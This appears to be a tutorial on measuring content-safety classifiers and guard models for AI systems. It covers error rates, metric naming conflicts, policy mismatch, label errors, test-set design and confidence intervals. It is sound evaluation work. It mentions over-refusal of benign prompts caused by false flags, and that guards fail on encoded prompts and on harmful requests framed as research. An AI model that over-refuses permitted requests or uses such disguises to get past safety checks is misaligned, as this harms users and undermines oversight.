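# How to measure whether a content-safety classifier flags harmful content

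## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A content-safety classifier is a program that examines content passing through an AI system and decides whether to flag it as harmful. The content may be a user's request, the model's reply, or the numbers the model computes while producing the reply. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect, and most chat applications add classifiers as a further safeguard. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe the practice as widespread and tell developers to expect classifiers to miss some harmful content and block some harmless (or "benign") content.

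To find out how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, a tester runs it on items whose correct labels are already known and counts the results. Simple, standard formulas turn these counts into a few rates. But papers disagree on what to call the rates, and sometimes on which class counts as a hit, so the same word can mean opposite things in two papers.

### Where the classifiers sit and what a flag triggers

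The most common kind of safety classifier is the guard model, a language model that developers have trained or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's message before the protected model receives it, or check the model's reply. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) uses a guard at each point, so a harmful prompt succeeds only if it gets past the first guard, the model and the second guard. Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a guard can check that too. *TRACE* (2026) therefore scores guards separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response.

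Public guard models differ in size and method. A comparison in *Exstill* (2026) included two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe". It also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 21 billion parameters and received a written policy in its prompt. Size matters because a guard that screens live traffic delays every message. François and colleagues suggest that a developer might run a small guard in production and a much larger one offline, for jobs such as cleaning training data, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

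A probe is a small classifier whose input is the protected model's internal state rather than the text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word, and developers train the probe on these activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares a probe that follows the activations from layer to layer with four guard models that received only the raw text. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model through a web interface usually does not have.

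Steering methods change a model's activations while it runs, usually with a steering vector. According to *GAPS* (2026), researchers typically compute this vector as the average difference between activations from examples of a desired behaviour and activations from examples of an undesired one, then add it to the model's activations as it writes. Plain steering does this at every step, whatever the context. If the desired behaviour is refusal, this pushes the model towards refusing ordinary questions too, so conditional methods add a detection step, called the gate, before steering.

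In Conditional Activation Steering, as *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes it, the gate compares the model's activations with a "condition vector" that represents harmful content, and does so only while the model processes the prompt. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the method adds the refusal vector. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests the same method, first picks the gate that best separates harmful from benign prompts, then tunes the remaining settings. It therefore treats the gate as a separate classifier, and one can measure the gate's errors without steering the model.

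Systems respond to a flag in different ways. A chatbot typically returns a stock refusal such as "I can't help you with this request." A steering method pushes the model towards writing its own refusal. Agents are models that carry out actions such as sending files or moving objects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate for agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The gate checks each proposed action and either lets it run or sends it back for revision.

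Changing how a system responds to flagged prompts does not correct the detector's mistakes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared a canned refusal with steering that amplified the model's own tendency to refuse, using the same harm detector to trigger both. On OR-Bench-hard, a difficult set of benign prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 21%. The system refused all of the flagged prompts with the canned refusal and 94% of them with steering. Across the whole set, it refused 47.5% of prompts with the canned refusal and 46.3% with steering. The model refused 32.5% without either intervention, and most of the additional refusals were due to the detector's false flags.

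### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most flags are based on a numeric score. In the Llama Guard design, the guard's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) shows how to turn this word into a score. If the word is "unsafe", the score is the probability the guard assigned to it; if the word is "safe", the score is one minus that probability. A guard that writes "safe" with probability 0.8 therefore gives the item a harm score of 0.2. Probes and gates compute their scores differently. The gate in *REINS* (2026) averages certain features of the model's activations over the prompt, and its score is the cosine similarity between that average and a pattern typical of harmful prompts.

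The threshold turns the score into a decision. With s(x) for the score of item x and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

flag x if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise let it pass.

If the operator lowers τ, the classifier usually flags more harmful items and more benign ones, and raising τ usually reduces both. A classifier that outputs a score therefore has a pair of error rates for each threshold, and a published pair applies to the threshold at which it was measured.

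Not every classifier has an adjustable threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a general-purpose language model that is instructed to act as a judge and returns only 1 for "block" or 0 for "pass". Changing these instructions changes the classifier's errors, as moving a threshold would in other classifiers.

### The four outcomes

In statistics "positive" means that the thing a test looks for is present. It carries no sense of approval. For a safety classifier the natural choice is to call harmful items positive and benign items negative. Zhao and colleagues do this with risky actions, and so do Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, who state outright that "unsafe" is their positive class. Every item in a test then ends in one of four ways:

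- a true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the classifier flags;
- a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it lets pass, in short a miss;
- a false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flags, in short a false alarm;
- a true negative (TN) is a benign item that it lets pass.

A hypothetical classifier is tested on 1,000 harmful items and 1,000 benign ones. It catches 900 of the harmful items and wrongly flags 50 of the benign ones.

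| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (TP) | 100 (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 50 (FP) | 950 (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

All the basic rates come from these four counts.

| Rate | Formula | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the harmful items does the classifier flag? | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 |
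| Miss rate (false negative rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | What share of the harmful items gets through? | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 |
| True negative rate (specificity) | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of the benign items does it leave alone? | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | What share of the benign items does it wrongly flag? | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the flagged items is harmful? | 900 / 950 = 0.947 |
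| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | What share of all items does it label correctly? | 1,850 / 2,000 = 0.925 |

The true positive rate and the miss rate both have the number of harmful items as their denominator, so they add up to 1 and don't depend on how the classifier treats benign content. The true negative rate and the false positive rate also add up to 1, but their denominator is the number of benign items. The first pair shows what share of dangerous requests the classifier misses, and the second shows how often innocent users are refused.

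A classifier's detection of harmful content and its false flags on harmless content have to be measured separately. In the *Exstill* comparison, one of the new guards came within a point of the larger Qwen3Guard at detecting harm. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it flagged 9.8%, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

Precision depends on both the harmful and the benign items, since flagged items come from both. The 0.947 figure therefore holds only for an evenly split test set, and it falls when harmful items are rarer. Accuracy also depends on both. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, it is the midpoint between 0.90 and 0.95, but on an uneven set the larger class counts for more. When Zhao and colleagues asked language models to predict which of an agent's actions would turn out risky, accuracy could look fairly strong while the models missed a substantial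 share of the risky cases, because correct verdicts on the many harmless actions kept it high. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

These rates are estimates from a sample. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* reports a 95% confidence interval for each proportion, and the same formula gives an interval of about 0.88 to 0.92 for the invented classifier's true positive rate. If the classifier had caught 90 of 100 harmful items, the rate would still be 0.90, but the interval would widen to roughly 0.82 to 0.95.

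### When the same word means something else

Papers use different names for the miss rate and the true negative rate. For the miss rate, *ExpGuard* (2026) uses "safety slips" and *BanglaShield* (2026) uses "unsafe-as-safe rate". *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* calls the miss rate "risk" and the true negative rate "utility". *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports the true negative rate as "accuracy on benign prompts", which is not comparable with overall accuracy.

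The abbreviation ASR means different things in different papers. In the biosecurity paper, it stands for attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get through the entire pipeline, so lower is better. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses it for attack safety rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the model itself refuses, so higher is better. Neither is the guard's true positive rate, which *ConceptGuard* reports separately.

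Changing the positive class does more damage, because the metrics keep their standard names but measure different things. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies models that refuse too much, so it reasonably takes compliance as the positive class and counts a prompt that the model answers as a hit. If someone scored the invented classifier that way, with "let pass" as the positive verdict and benign items as the positives, recall would be 950 / 1,000 = 0.95, which is the true negative rate from the table above. The "false positive rate" would be 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, which is the miss rate. Precision would become the share of passed items that are benign, 950 / 1,050 or about 0.905. Accuracy would stay at 0.925 because it treats both classes alike, so a reader who checks only accuracy will not notice the change.

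Some tests measure something other than harm. *RealGuard* (2026) scores its guard on detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals, where a model has declined a request. A high score on refusal detection shows that the guard can tell a refusal from an answer, but not whether the request should have been refused.

Even when "unsafe" is the positive class, the meaning of a false positive depends on which safe items the test includes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests automated judges on replies to risky questions, so a false positive is a safe reply to a risky question that the judge marks as unsafe. The paper warns that its false-positive rate does not measure how often a system would refuse benign questions, since the test contains none.

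The positives can also include prompts that a guard should not block. *BanglaShield* grades prompts on four levels and counts the top three as unsafe, but refusal is the correct response only for the top two. For the mildest unsafe level, the correct response is a useful or safe completion. Letting one of these mild prompts through therefore counts as a miss, even though blocking it would be wrong by the benchmark's own standard. When comparing two papers, it is safest to check which items are in each rate's denominator rather than rely on the rate's name.

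The four counts alone don't show whether a classifier recognizes harm or only words that often appear with it. Suppose nearly all the harmful items in the invented test set name a weapon or a drug, while nearly all the benign ones are recipes and homework questions. A program that only matched words against a list could then also catch 900 harmful items and wrongly flag 50 benign ones, giving the same four counts as a classifier that could tell harmful content from harmless. To conclude from 0.90 and 0.95 that the classifier flags content because it is harmful, a tester also needs to know more about the items and their labels, real traffic, and the model behind the classifier.

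## Deciding what counts as harmful and building the test set

Labeling test items as harmful requires a safety policy, a document that defines what counts as harm. Organizations write very different policies, so the same message can break one and comply with another. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media, and extracted over 1,000 separate rules. They point out that a category such as privacy violation can mean different things on a social network and in a human resources department.

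### When the classifier and the benchmark follow different policies

A guard model usually has its own policy on what counts as harmful, which its developers built in through the training data. If the people who labelled the benchmark followed a different policy, the disagreements count as errors. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a Polish guard model of the same name that flags hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers deliberately left out disinformation, copyright violations and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The model would therefore score misses on a benchmark that counts disinformation as harmful, and false alarms on one that treats swearing as harmless, even when it works as its developers intended.

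A mismatch between a guard's policy and the test set's labels can cause large measurement errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items labeled harmful fall outside the guard's policy, and 50 of 1,000 items labeled benign contain swearing that the policy forbids. A guard that applied this policy perfectly would still have a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

A classifier can miss harmful items because its policy covers fewer types of harm than the test set does. This probably happened in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which converts seven benchmarks into one flag-or-pass test. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, and the 9-billion-parameter version missed 50.2% of the harmful items while flagging 3.8% of the benign ones. It missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 harm categories. But policy may not be the whole explanation,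 because in *TRACE* the same version flagged safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content. The two tests use different items and labels, and neither isolates the cause.

A guard's detection rate can also vary widely between fields. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and found that Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of the items that broke rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. A figure this low could mean that the guard's policy doesn't include those rules, or that the guard fails to apply them. The tester can find out by checking which of the missed items the policy covers. Retraining or replacing the guard makes sense for items the policy leaves out, while a different threshold may be enough for those it covers.

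Some guards avoid part of the problem by taking a policy as input each time they run. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnostic prescriptions. A guard trained to block all critical medical questions might flag the wellness advice, whereas a guard given the startup's policy could in principle apply the distinction. The policy still has to define that distinction clearly. In one *TRACE* example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, although the benchmark's label was safe. A policy with examples of both allowed and prohibited content for each rule helps the people who label the items as well as the guard.

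### Comparing guards that use different categories

Guards divide up harm differently, so a tester who compares several has to decide what to score them against. Wróbel and colleagues describe several approaches. The Llama Guard paper put each benchmark's categories into the guard's prompt, which works only for guards that accept instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian paper let each guard use its own categories but scored them all against the benchmark's label of harmful or benign. The Qwen3Guard paper did much the same. The ShieldGemma paper used the benchmark's categories on some datasets and ShieldGemma's own on others.

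Wróbel and colleagues scored each guard against its own categories. They ran the guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users and collected every text that at least one guard flagged. Two annotators then judged each text separately under each guard's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Guard | Prompts flagged, out of 3,000 | Correct under the guard's own policy | Precision |
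|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.82% |

A policy mismatch can't explain the low scores, since more than nine in ten flags from the smallest Llama Guard were wrong by its own rules. But Bielik Guard's developers ran this comparison themselves, in the language they built it for. They also labelled only flagged texts, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts went unflagged by every guard, and the comparison gives no true positive rates. For the same reason, their "false positive rate" is the number of false alarms divided by all 3,000 prompts rather than by the benign ones. This makes little difference if few of the prompts are harmful.

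Scoring a guard against its own categories shows whether it works as its developers intended. A guard with a very narrow policy could score perfectly and still miss most of what an operator wants to block. Shared labels are better for choosing between guards, provided they come from the operator's own policy, but they don't show whether a guard scored badly because of its policy or because it recognizes harm poorly. An operator can compare the guards and find the reasons for their errors by first scoring them all against the shared labels, then relabelling each guard's errors under that guard's own policy.

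### Labelling the request, the reasoning and the reply

The policy also has to be applied to a specific part of an exchange, because some parts may be harmful and others harmless. A harmful request may receive a harmless refusal, and a model may write dangerous details in its reasoning before it refuses. *TRACE* includes a request for help hiding mace from airport security. The model described ways to conceal it in its reasoning, then declined to help in its final response. A single label for the whole exchange would be wrong about at least one part.

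To build the benchmark, the researchers gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four reasoning models. Two had their usual safety training, and two were versions edited to suppress refusals, which supplied more unsafe text. After removing incomplete outputs, they had 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response, and they labelled each part separately. Of the distinct prompts, 57% were unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the responses.

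They then tested 18 guards. Each guard classified the prompt alone, then the prompt with the reasoning, then the prompt with the response. The table shows F1, which combines precision and true positive rate, for some of the guards. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard, separate from the POLY-GUARD benchmark.

| Guard | Prompt | Reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.17% | 82.57% | 84.15% |
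| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.27% | 84.26% | 86.11% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.43% | 75.73% | 83.64% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.37% | 59.63% | 69.86% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.52% | 50.73% | 62.92% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.75% | 66.31% | 70.53% |

WildGuard is close to the best guards on prompts but far behind them on reasoning, so its prompt score would be a poor guide for an operator who wants to screen reasoning. The average scores are harder to compare across prompts, reasoning and responses because F1 depends on the share of harmful items. A classifier that flagged everything would have a true positive rate of 1 and a precision equal to that share, so its F1 would be roughly 70% on the prompts, 63% on the reasoning and 62% on the responses. Much of the average drop from prompts to reasoning could therefore come from the mix of items. The gap between reasoning and responses is more informative because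 the guards did worse on reasoning even though the two sets have almost the same share of harmful items.

Other benchmarks label different kinds of text. Among those that Hu combined, XSTest and WildGuard's test set label the user's prompt, BeaverTails labels a prompt together with its response, and ToxiGen labels a statement about a group of people. If a tester gives the classifier only the BeaverTails prompts, a correct flag on a harmful question can count as a false alarm because the response was harmless. The tester should give the classifier the same text the annotators judged.

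### Where the labels come from

Labels come from people, language models, or the way the items were made. For Bielik Guard, over 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text. In the evaluation, a text belonged to a category if at least 60% of its raters put it there, so a text that four of seven raters called hateful would not count as hate. Wróbel and colleagues trained the model on the percentages themselves because they think disagreement shows how ambiguous a text is.

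*TRACE* takes its labels from a majority vote of three language models, each of which had to quote the passage that justified its verdict. If no model in the majority supplied an exact quotation, a person relabelled the item. Kang and colleagues instead had language models with little or no safety training write texts that broke a chosen rule, then rewrite them to comply with the rule while keeping the topic. These labels take little effort to produce, but they are correct only if the model followed its instructions.

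The wording of those instructions matters when a language model does the labelling. *PolyGuard* (2025), the paper on the multilingual guard, uses GPT-4o to label two datasets that mix unsafe prompts with some innocuous ones. It labels each dataset twice, once with the instructions from Llama Guard 3 and once with those from another guard, Aegis 1.0, which produces two sets of "correct" answers for the same prompts.

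Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.80. Recent safety datasets report similar values. Suleymanov and colleagues report 0.786 for three annotators who labelled responses to jailbreaks. In *TRACE*, a human check of 1,000 instances gave 0.84 against the benchmark's labels. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes agreement on WildGuard's test set as moderate to substantial, terms that conventionally cover kappas from 0.40 to 0.80. On an evenly split set, two annotators with kappas in that range would disagree on 10 to 30% of items. A majority vote corrects some of these disagreements, so the final labels should be better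 than any one annotator's.

Hu checked existing labels by having two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On XSTest, both models matched all the original labels. On Aegis, their kappas against the original labels were 0.68 and 0.61, or about four or five disagreements each, but their kappa with each other was 0.91. This suggests that some Aegis labels are doubtful, or that the models interpreted the policy differently from the original annotators. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

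### What label errors do to the rates

A few wrong labels can make a good classifier fail a test. Suppose an operator will accept a false positive rate of at most 1%, and 20 of the 1,000 test items labeled benign are harmful. A perfect classifier would flag those 20 and none of the other 980, so its measured false positive rate would be 2% and it would fail.

More generally, if a share e of the "benign" items is really harmful, the measured rate is

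measured false positive rate = (1 − e) × real false positive rate + e × true positive rate.

This formula assumes that the classifier catches mislabelled harmful items as often as other harmful items. Suppose e = 2% and two classifiers each flag 0.5% of truly benign items. If one catches 90% of harmful content and the other only 50%, their measured false positive rates are about 2.3% and 1.5%. The worse detector appears to raise fewer false alarms because it misses more of the mislabelled items.

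Errors among the "harmful" items lower the measured true positive rate instead. If 5% of them are really benign, a perfect classifier scores 95%.

Such mistakes do appear in published benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines a sample of one guard's errors on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Some prompts labeled "safe" were questions about lethal methods or covert poisoning. However, the people who build a guard have an interest in blaming the labels, and a review limited to its apparent errors can only raise its score. A fairer review would also include a random sample of items where the guard's output matches the label, and would hide that output from the reviewers.

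Another option is to drop ambiguous items. In Hu's test on ToxiGen, where people rated toxicity from 1 to 5, items rated 1 or 2 count as benign, items rated 4 or 5 count as harmful, and the 3s are left out. This gives cleaner labels, but real users also write borderline messages, so the resulting rates are for an easier task than the one the classifier will face.

### Choosing the mix of items

A test set needs both ordinary benign requests, which make up most of what a typical chat application receives, and hard negatives, which are benign items that resemble harmful ones. Examples of hard negatives include the prompts in *GLiGuard* that use "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, the 250 safe prompts of ten types in XSTest, and the rewritten texts in *POLY-GUARD*. Carefully matched pairs can also test whether a classifier reacts to wording or to harm.

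Testing only on ordinary requests can't expose a classifier that merely matches words. Hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, can expose it, but a set made up only of them gives a much higher false positive rate than most users would experience. If a classifier flags 20% of hard negatives and 0.5% of ordinary requests, its false positive rate is about 10% on an even mix of the two, but about 0.7% when only 1% of benign traffic is hard negatives. Publishing the two rates separately lets each operator weight them to match its own traffic.

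The mix of harmful items in the test set matters just as much. The first version of Bielik Guard was too sensitive to crime-related content, so its developers adjusted the threshold for that category. On their own test set, where under 5% of the texts concern crime, the smaller model's true positive rate fell only from 81.3% to 80.8%. On another Polish dataset, where 97% of the prompts concern crime, it fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. An operator who saw only the first result would have missed the larger drop.

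Disguised requests also belong in the test set if attackers are likely to use them. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard 8B had the highest F1 of all the guards on prompts, at 91.17%, but its F1 on encoded prompts, such as those written in a Caesar cipher, was 4.60%.

An item's source can also reveal its label. *TRACE* draws its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a collection of test prompts, and its safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A classifier could partly separate the two by distinguishing test prompts from natural conversation. Taking harmful and benign items from the same source reduces this risk.

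### Overlap with the training data

A classifier can also score well because its developers trained it on the test items or very similar ones, so that the score partly reflects memory. *TRACE* lists S-Eval as the training data of Octopus, one of the guards it tests, so Octopus may have had an advantage on the unsafe prompts. In *Safety-Flag*, the training data of WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, and Hu reports those results separately. Benchmarks can also overlap with each other. *ExpGuard* uses one public test set that shares its pool of prompts with BeaverTails, so a guard trained on BeaverTails has an advantage on both.

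Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

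With 145 new prompts, Young puts the margin of error at about 8 points, so chance cannot explain a fall of 57 points. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as academic research or corporate business, which may make them harder for any guard to classify. The mix of prompts also differed. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, whereas the public group included hundreds of benign items, and accuracy combines results from both classes. The paper's table of sources also adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. The experiment gives good reason to distrust scores on public prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from memorization.

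*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper drop. A small detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it caught none of the harmful ones. The paper presents this as evidence of memorization, but a policy mismatch could produce the same result. The JailbreakBench items are plain descriptions of harmful and benign behaviour, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would find none. *GuardNet* also counts these prompts as unseen, while Young classes JailbreakBench as a public dataset. Whether a prompt is unseen depends on what each classifier's developers trained it on, and many don't publish that.

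A classifier may have seen public test items in training, so a tester can write new items and keep them private. The new items should match the public ones in topic, style and share of harmful content. Otherwise, a lower score on the new items could mean that they are harder rather than that the classifier memorized the public ones.

### How many items to include

The last choice is the number of items, which affects the confidence interval around each rate. A common way to calculate that interval is the Wilson formula. If a classifier catches a share p of n harmful items, the 95% interval runs from c − h to c + h, where z = 1.96 and

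c = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

h = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

The table applies this to a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful items in samples of different sizes.

| Harmful items caught | 95% interval for the true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A test set with 1,000 harmful items measures the overall detection rate precisely but may contain only 20 items about a category such as child safety. If the classifier catches 18 of them, it could still be missing nearly a third of such content. Even if it catches all 20, its true detection rate for that category could plausibly be as low as 84%. Measuring a rate near 90% to within about five percentage points takes around 140 items per category, or about 1,900 harmful items for a policy with 14 categories. Many published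 tests are far smaller. Suleymanov and colleagues used 180 items from BeaverTails, which would be about 13 for each of its 14 categories even if all of them were harmful. Testing whether a classifier meets a strict limit on false alarms also requires many benign items.

Ranking classifiers takes fewer items when their scores differ a lot. Hu repeatedly drew 100 items per benchmark, and five general-purpose models whose F1 scores were already far apart ranked in the same order every time. For classifiers with closer scores, Young used McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same items and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. If b is the number of items only the first gets right and c is the number only the second gets right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b is 40 and c is 20, the statistic is 6.7,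 so the first classifier's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. The 5,000 sets in *TRACE* come from at most 1,993 prompts, and a guard that misjudges one response to a prompt is likely to misjudge another response to the same prompt. Treating the sets as independent would make the interval too narrow. A tester can correct for this by resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, to estimate the uncertainty.

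## Reading precision, true positive rate and true negative rate together

On a test set split evenly between harmful and benign items, a classifier that misses 30% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones has an accuracy of 84%. Swapping the two error rates gives the same accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't be used to choose between the two classifiers, even though an operator who worries about dangerous requests would choose differently from one who worries about refusing customers.

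### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Hu built Safety-Flag to measure the two errors separately. It takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen, ToxiChat (offensive language in dialogue) and Ethics (moral and immoral actions). About half the items in each sample are harmful. Six general-purpose models, four dedicated guards and three reference models classified the same items. The general-purpose models chose between "flag" (A) and "do not flag" (B), while each guard used its own output format.

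In Hu's label check, the two language models had kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 against the original labels across all 150 items. On an evenly split set, that means each disagreed with the original labels on about 5 to 7% of items. Label errors on that scale can't explain the largest differences between the models being tested, although the two language models may share some mistakes.

The table shows eight of the general-purpose and reference models. The precision column is calculated from the published error rates for an even mix.

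| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.913 | 0.814 | 0.83 | 0.864 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.89 | 0.856 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.751 | 0.943 | 0.93 | 0.847 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.925 | 0.728 | 0.77 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.739 | 0.849 | 0.83 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.898 | 0.597 | 0.69 | 0.745 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.459 | 0.902 | 0.82 | 0.678 |
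| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.923 | 0.152 | 0.52 | 0.536 |

OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini has higher accuracy than Google's Gemma-2-9B, but it misses about three times as much harmful content (24.9% against 7.5%), while Gemma wrongly flags nearly five times as much benign content as gpt-4.1-mini. At the bottom of the table, Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. Most of these models are small and older, so the numbers are examples of how the measures work, not a ranking of today's systems.

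None of the three rates is enough by itself to judge a classifier. OLMo and the two Qwen models have almost the same precision, so their flags are about equally likely to be correct, yet the larger Qwen model catches twice as much harmful content as OLMo. Llama and Gemma have almost the same true positive rate, but Llama gets it by flagging nearly everything. OLMo has one of the highest true negative rates because it rarely flags anything.

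The three rates are also connected. On an evenly split set,

precision = true positive rate / (true positive rate + false positive rate).

Once a reader knows the other two rates and the mix of items, precision adds no new information about the classifier.

The dedicated guards made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but some missed many harmful items. Excluding Ethics, which falls outside their policies, the guards wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 18.7% of benign items, against an average of 32.9% for the six general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average considerably, but even without it the average is about 23%, higher than any guard's rate. The guards' miss rates varied far more. WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items, though its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma missed about half.

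Averages over seven benchmarks can also hide reversals. OLMo wrongly flagged 41% of the benign Aegis items and missed only 21% of the harmful ones, the opposite of its overall pattern. The question format mattered too. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in a test of four models on three benchmarks, and which error was larger changed in 4 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. On Ethics, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items and wrongly flagging 3% of benign ones to missing 2% and wrongly flagging 73%. Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, so its tendency to flag everything probably came partly from a bias toward option A. A tester who uses a general-purpose model as a classifier should run the test with both letter assignments.

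### Scores that combine the rates

Researchers often want a single number for ranking classifiers. Four common ones combine the counts TP, FP, TN and FN in different ways.

| Score | Formula | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The number of benign items correctly left alone |
| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | How common harmful items are, and so how many flags are false |
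| Youden's J | true positive rate + true negative rate − 1 | The same as for balanced accuracy |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | Which of the two errors is more common |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is low if either of them is low. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J always rank classifiers in the same order, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The Matthews correlation measures how closely the flags match the labels, from −1 for a classifier that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. None of these four measures shows whether the errors are mainly missed harmful content or wrongly flagged harmless content. For example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90 has the same balanced accuracy as one with those two rates swapped.

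Youden's J has a concrete meaning when a classifier serves as a measuring instrument. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a judge that estimates how often different models break a safety rule. If a model breaks it in a share x of its replies, the judge reports

measured share = true positive rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x).

The measured difference between two models' shares is the true difference multiplied by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5. If J is zero, the judge's measured shares are the same for both models, however much their true shares differ.

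The name "F1" also covers several formulas. Hu's ranking uses macro-F1, which averages the ordinary F1 with a second F1 that treats benign items as the positives. OLMo has a macro-F1 of 0.639 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.443. Their order reverses on the ordinary F1, where their error rates give OLMo about 0.59 and Llama about 0.67, because Llama's failure on benign items counts for less. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard against prompt injections and jailbreaks, reports both versions on one of its test sets, with 0.866 for macro-F1 and 0.852 for F1 on the unsafe class. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that researchers use even the name "macro-F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5.

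### A classifier that flags everything

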